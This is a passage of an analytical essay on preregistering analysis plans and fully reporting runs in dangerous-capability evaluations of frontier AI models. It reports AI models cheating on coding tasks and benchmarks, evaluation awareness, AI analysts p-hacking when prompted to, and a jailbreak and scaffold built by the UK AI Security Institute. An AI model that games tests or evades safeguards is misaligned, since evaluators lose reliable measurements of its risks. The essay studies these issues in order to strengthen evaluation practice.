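| Scaffold | Engineers tune prompts and tools on 20 separate tasks for at least 150 hours, and continue until 30 hours pass without improvement. They then freeze the scaffold |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per attempt. The team repeats 12 of the tasks with 100 million |
| Grader | A program checks for a secret text that only a successful attack reveals. Two people who don't know the score review 50 passes and 50 failures |
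| Exclusions | The team reruns any attempt in which a test machine crashed. It scores cheating both as success and as failure, and uses the higher result. Refusals count as failures |
| Threshold | 50% overall, or 60% in any category |
| Decision rule | The company rules out the capability only if both versions score below 40% overall and below 60% in every category. Otherwise, it applies the stronger safeguards |
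| No rule-out | The company can't rule out the capability if the helpful-only version refuses more than 5% of attempts, or if the larger budget raises the score on the 12 tasks by more than 10 points |
| Deviations | The team logs each change with its date, its reason and whether anyone had seen a score. It publishes the result under the original rule as well |

The gap between 40% and 50% allows for luck. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model either solves a task within ten attempts or doesn't. A model that can solve half of all such tasks would score below 40% about 5% of the time, so the company would wrongly clear it at most that often. A model that can solve 30% of the tasks in every category would not be cleared about 10% of the time. These figures are for one version of the model. Testing two versions and requiring both to pass makes it less likely that the company wrongly clears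 a model, but more likely that it fails to clear one it should.

The company can calculate these rates before the test only because it has committed not to change *k* or drop a category later. The rates account for chance variation in the tasks and attempts, but not for the effect of a poor scaffold.

### Can a fixed plan keep up with the model?

The most serious objection is that elicitation has to adapt to the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the token budget, from 10 million to 100 million, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A plan that fixed the budget at 10 million tokens and had no further check would have produced a score that was too low.

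A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance how it will adapt the scaffold, instead of fixing the scaffold itself. In the example plan, engineers can change anything while working on the 20 tuning tasks, but they can't see how a change affects the 60 tasks that count toward the result. OpenAI recommends a related approach for comparing systems, with fixed tasks, scoring and budgets, and scaffolds chosen up front.

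If an engineer thinks of a better scaffold halfway through the test, the developer should try it, record a dated amendment and publish both scores. As long as the decision is based on the higher score, the change can't make a dangerous model easier to clear. The developer can therefore freely allow amendments that can only raise the measured capability, while being strict about any that could lower it.

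Developers also keep training their models until shortly before release, so a plan may name a snapshot that nobody will use. Thomas and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem because their model didn't exist. They recommend criteria precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies. A developer can similarly register a rule for choosing the snapshot. If there is no time to repeat the test on the final model, the developer should present the results as evidence about the earlier one.

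Anthropic's reason for not specifying its evaluations in advance, that tests become obsolete as models improve, is reasonable for a policy meant to last for years. A plan for a single model only has to predate the results, so it can be a week old. Vaccaro's staged option also lets researchers specify a backup set of harder tasks. In a risk test, a near-perfect score on the original set should still count against a rule-out claim, whatever the harder set shows.

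In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers and no less novel or creative. This is some evidence against the worry that fixed plans discourage unexpected discoveries. A risk report can include unplanned findings in an exploratory section. If testers find an alarming behaviour, the developer should take it seriously even though nobody planned to look for it. An unplanned reassuring result needs a new, planned test before it can support a rule-out claim.

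### Who holds the plan

A plan kept only in the company's own files is weak evidence that the analysis was fixed before the results were known. The company could have written the plan after the test, or written several and shown only the convenient one. Public registries guard against some of this. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes plans public after an embargo.

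A developer may have good reasons not to publish a hacking test, since the tasks could help attackers or end up in a model's training data. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. The hash proves that the file existed by a certain date, but not that the developer had no other plans, so an outside party should receive the full text and count the plans the developer deposits. The developer could also run the test in secret before depositing anything, which is why the outside evaluator in the example keeps the tasks as well.

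Whoever holds the plan needs to allow honest changes to it. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a protocol for AI evaluations in which evaluators register their goals, design and project plan before they run anything. They can return to an earlier stage if they document and justify the deviation. COMPare's experience suggests that someone then has to compare the plan with the final report and be free to publish the differences. A few hours of checking per test would be little work compared with the test itself.

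Outside review of the plan could also catch a weak test before it produces a reassuring result. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that elicitation was adequate, for review by independent experts. Under the proposal, development would stop if the justification was inadequate. A developer could benefit from the review even without that penalty, much as researchers submitting a registered report benefit from criticism while they can still change the method.

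### Who has fixed a plan for a frontier model

No developer, independent evaluator or government institute appears to have published a complete analysis plan before testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Some may have unpublished internal plans.

Academic researchers have fixed their analyses in advance for other subjects. Besides Thomas and colleagues, one example is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a study of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before collecting its main data, the team saved its predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and grading scripts in a repository that records every edit. Its software also checked the model's version after every call and stopped if the version had changed. The owner of such a repository can rewrite its history, so a copy held by an outside party would have made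 the record stronger. But the study shows that fixing the analysis in advance is practical even when the testers don't control the model.

Among evaluators, METR comes closest to fixing its analysis in advance with its measurement of time horizons. It applies the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting method to each batch of models, and when it changed its tasks and software, it reported the change and retested models. This leaves much less room for choice than designing a new test for each model, though METR still had to use its judgement when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

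Developers have mostly fixed thresholds in advance, and a threshold is only one part of an analysis plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the features that about a dozen companies' policies share. Anthropic's 2023 policy also fixed the number of tries per task, but its tasks were placeholders.

Two of the people behind PREP-Eval work at a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, but the protocol is a proposal and not a legal requirement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes preregistration and the pre-run protocol in its framework for what evaluators should document. The cards themselves, which cover only what evaluators are likely to publish, omit both and rely on separate registries to hold the plans.

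## Reporting every attempt and every result

To check that a developer kept to its analysis plan, readers need to know everything it ran. Full reporting helps even without a plan, because a developer that publishes every result can't hide the ones it dislikes.

### From counts to scores

A full report starts with a list of runs that gives each run's date, model version, settings, score and how it ended. The testing software should add each run as it starts, because a developer can also select results by abandoning runs early. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, and the developer abandons any run in which the model has passed more than half of the first 40. The finished runs will have an average score of about 46%, even if the developer publishes all of them.

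Readers also need the number of attempts and successes for each task, with cheating counted separately. The invented example below has only six tasks.

| Task | Category | Attempts | Honest passes | Passes by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Networks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Networks | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Networks | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| D | Analysing programs | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| E | Analysing programs | 20 | 11 | 0 |
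| F | Analysing programs | 20 | 16 | 2 |

If cheating counts as success, the model passed 36 of 120 attempts, so its pass@1 is 30%. For pass@10, the reader applies the standard estimator to each task, which gives 0% for no passes in 20 attempts, 50% for one, 76% for two, 96% for four, and 100% for eleven or more. The average over the six tasks is 70%. The reader can use the same counts to calculate a score for either category, whether or not cheating counts as success.

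| Tasks | pass@1, cheating fails | pass@1, cheating passes | pass@10, cheating fails | pass@10, cheating passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 25% | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| Networks | 3% | 5% | 25% | 42% |
| Analysing programs | 47% | 55% | 83% | 99% |

If a developer publishes the counts, readers can work out the score for any *k* up to 20, so the developer doesn't have to publish every score. It still needs to publish separate counts for each prompt, scaffold and budget it tried.

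Readers can also calculate error bars from the counts, but their size depends on the claim. The standard error of the 30% is about 3 points for a claim about how the model would do on another try at these six tasks, and about 14 points for a claim about other tasks of the same kind. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government institutes that test AI, recommends an interval for the second kind of claim. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, that interval runs from 74% to 89%.

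The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice to the evaluator. The paper includes example answers with invented figures, one of which reports an average of 47.3% over ten runs and an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone would produce an interval about that wide, so this one probably leaves out the uncertainty from which questions were on the test.

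Reporting only the share of transcripts at or above a cut-off also hides detail. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts in an automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 means that evidence from inside the model links its suspicion of a test to something it did. Readers can't tell from this figure whether most of those transcripts scored 6 or 10, or how many others scored 5. One line giving the number of transcripts at each of the ten scores would show both.

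### Plotting every reasonable analysis

The twelve scores in the second table are enough for a small specification curve. The analyst plots them from lowest to highest and marks under each point which choices produced it. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, published the method in 2020. Sara Steegen and colleagues had described a similar method, multiverse analysis, in 2016, in which the analyst also runs every reasonable combination of choices and looks at all the results together.

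Five of the twelve scores are above a 50% threshold. Four of them use pass@10, and none of the five is for the network tasks. Changing the rule for cheating moves only one score across the threshold, from 47% to 55%. A reader can therefore see that the conclusion depends mostly on how many attempts an attacker gets and which kind of hacking matters.

For a rule-out claim, the highest scores on the curve matter most. The fact that seven of the twelve scores are below the threshold doesn't show that the model is probably safe. The developer could add a poor scaffold that produces twelve more low scores, and then 19 of 24 would be below the threshold without any change to the model.

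### Thousands of AI analysts

Researchers have also measured the effect of analytic choices by giving many teams the same data. In one project, 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. Such projects take months or years to organise.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents. They used four language models and three datasets: the referee data, a METR trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and a long series of US election surveys. Every agent given the same dataset estimated the same quantity, but each could choose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical method to use. Each agent also received one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible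 and one described it as plausible. The fourth told the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis while staying within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking.

Across 4,946 runs, the agents' conclusions depended heavily on the persona. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the p-hacking persona than with the sceptical one on the election surveys, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. Most of this gap came from the instructions to seek support, since calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The result is therefore better evidence of how much a motivated analyst can change a conclusion than of how much honest analysts' conclusions vary. Still, agents that used sound methods on the election surveys disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

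A separate AI auditor read every transcript and rejected a third of the runs, including more than half of those with the two support-seeking personas. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs, compared with 26% to 48% of the other models'. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured its own model. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders favoured models from their own family.

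Bertran and colleagues argue that cheap AI analysis makes cherry-picking easier but also makes it practical to map the whole range of results. They want researchers who publish AI-generated analyses to include a specification curve and the exact prompts. They also tried a check that would suit risk reports, in which they gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee project and let the agents depart from it where they thought this was justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team hadn't written down made little difference.

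A developer could do the same by giving outside analysts its test logs and the method as its system card describes it. If the analysts calculated very different scores, the description would be missing something important. This is cheap for choices about analysis, but trying another scaffold or budget takes new runs, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each on ARC-AGI-3.

### What the reporting standards ask for

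STREAM is the most detailed current standard, with 28 criteria. McCaslin and colleagues refined them with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend beyond chemical and biological risks. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that concentrates on context, such as who the auditors are, who chose and paid them, and how readers can get errors corrected. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook gives advice to outside evaluators, so it isn't a promise about the company's own system cards.

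| Source | Attempts and runs | Grading | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Average or maximum score, its uncertainty, and the number of runs behind it | Origin of the answer key, details of the graders, and how far they agreed | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools and budget, plus results under major variations |
| Staufer and colleagues (audit cards) | Nothing specific | The procedure, the reasons for it and how to interpret the scores | The auditors' access to the model, computing power, time and funding |
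| AAIMES Network | Confidence intervals in almost all cases | Formula or code for the score, the judge model's version and prompt, and any human checks | Model version, temperature and prompts |
| OpenAI | Attempts, retries, tokens, time and cost | Refusals, and successes that the evaluators disqualified | Scaffold, tools, reasoning setting and safeguards |

OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how much a result depends on the successes they disqualified. Its example is METR's test of GPT-5.4, where the time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR excluded successes that came from cheating.

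These standards mostly concern what a model can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) advises on how to design, run and report tests of what a model does when it receives a risky request. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Readers therefore need to see results from the whole set, including the tests on which the new model did worse. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that, without the extra safeguards, the model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of harmful requests, slightly below Claude Sonnet 3.7's 98.96%.

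None of the four sources in the table requires developers to list every run or give counts for each task. STREAM requires the number of runs *included in* the published statistic, so a developer that ran a test five times and published only the lowest score could truthfully write "one run". STREAM also encourages a plot of all the scores but doesn't require it. Its criterion on major variations would limit selective reporting more, because a developer must either publish the results of tests with different tools or safeguards or state that it did none. However, changes to how the model samples its answers usually don't count as major variations.

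Developers and evaluators fall well short of even these limited requirements. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average of 0.86. The lowest average, 0.15, was for information on how the auditors were chosen and paid. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report could get full marks on outside review by saying that there had been none and explaining why.

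### Corrections with dates

Developers also need to record changes they make after publication. Anthropic puts a dated changelog at the front of its system cards. According to the changelog for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% in February 2026 after a better detector found three more cases of cheating. In March, it lowered two scores on the web-research test BrowseComp for the same reason.

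The March entry also shows that Anthropic chose different corrections for its single-agent and multi-agent scores. When one AI agent worked alone, Anthropic marked three tainted answers as wrong without rerunning the problems. When several agents worked together, it blocked the leaked sources and reran 11 tainted problems, and the agents still solved eight. The lone agent might also have solved some of its three problems without leaked sources, so the two corrected scores aren't quite comparable. The difference is tiny, but readers know about it only because Anthropic logged how it made each correction.

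The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains a more important correction. Anthropic gave the models coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, to see how often they would cheat. It first reported that Opus cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 10% when told not to. The correct figures were 19% and 7%. Anthropic published them in another document in August 2025 and corrected the card four weeks later, with a footnote giving the old and new numbers.

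But Anthropic didn't update the caption under the table. It still says that Opus does better than Sonnet with the instruction, and that the instruction cut cheating more than ninefold for Opus and 4.5-fold for Sonnet. The corrected table implies reductions of about 2.7-fold for Opus and 7.3-fold for Sonnet, which reverses the comparison. When developers correct a number, they should also list the conclusions that relied on it and say whether each still holds.

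### The costs of publishing everything

Publishing some details of a safety test would help attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute found a single jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied. According to OpenAI, the institute then built a scaffold that reused the jailbreak automatically. Publishing that scaffold would give criminals a working tool, but the institute could still publish how long its experts worked, how many attempts they made and how often they succeeded.

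Test questions can also leak into the training data of later models. The AAIMES Network warns that withholding a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. It recommends withholding a large share of each test. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones has probably been trained on the published ones.

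A list of runs might reveal commercial secrets, such as how many versions of a model a company trained and when. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company can't publish. Using code names and approximate dates would hide much of this, although competitors could still learn something from the number of entries.

Length is the easiest problem to solve, because the counts can go in a data file instead of the report. The Claude Opus 4.6 card already runs to more than 200 pages, and few people would read another hundred pages of counts. Sixty tasks, two versions of a model and ten settings would need 1,200 rows, which is a small spreadsheet.

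If a developer publishes 40 scores, some critic will quote only the most alarming one, even though it is probably partly due to chance. This risk is a good reason to name the main result in an analysis plan beforehand, but not to withhold the other 39.

### Counts without content, and a reviewer with the logs

Publishing counts without task content avoids most of these drawbacks. A developer can label its tasks with codes and publish only each task's category and its number of attempts, passes, refusals and instances of cheating. If it keeps the same codes from one report to the next, readers will notice when a task disappears. They still won't be able to judge whether the tasks were any good. Attackers could also use the category labels to learn where the model is strongest, though anyone with access to the model could find that out by trying.

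Different readers can also get different levels of detail. The AAIMES Network distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party and includes that party's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues intended this rule for hazardous material, but it would work equally well for a list of runs.

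Somebody outside the company has to confirm that the list is complete, because readers can't tell from published counts whether the developer left out a run. Without that, readers can only work out how many hidden tries would overturn a result, as Yang and Chen do for leaderboards with a sensitivity curve. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

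Reviewers with that kind of access could compare the list of runs with the testing software's logs and the developer's computing records. Every run uses computing power, so a hidden run should appear in the computing records unless somebody labelled it as other work. The reviewers could then publish a sentence such as "The developer started 41 runs and reported 37, and the other four crashed", without revealing any prompts. To confirm that the list is complete, they would have to search the records themselves instead of relying on what the developer supplies.

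Reviewers could look for unreported test runs by checking a random sample of runs in the computing records. If 5% of a large number of runs were missing from the report's list, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the chance would fall to 45%. One hidden run can be enough to change a conclusion, so reviewers should check every run of the tests whose scores came closest to a threshold and sample the rest.
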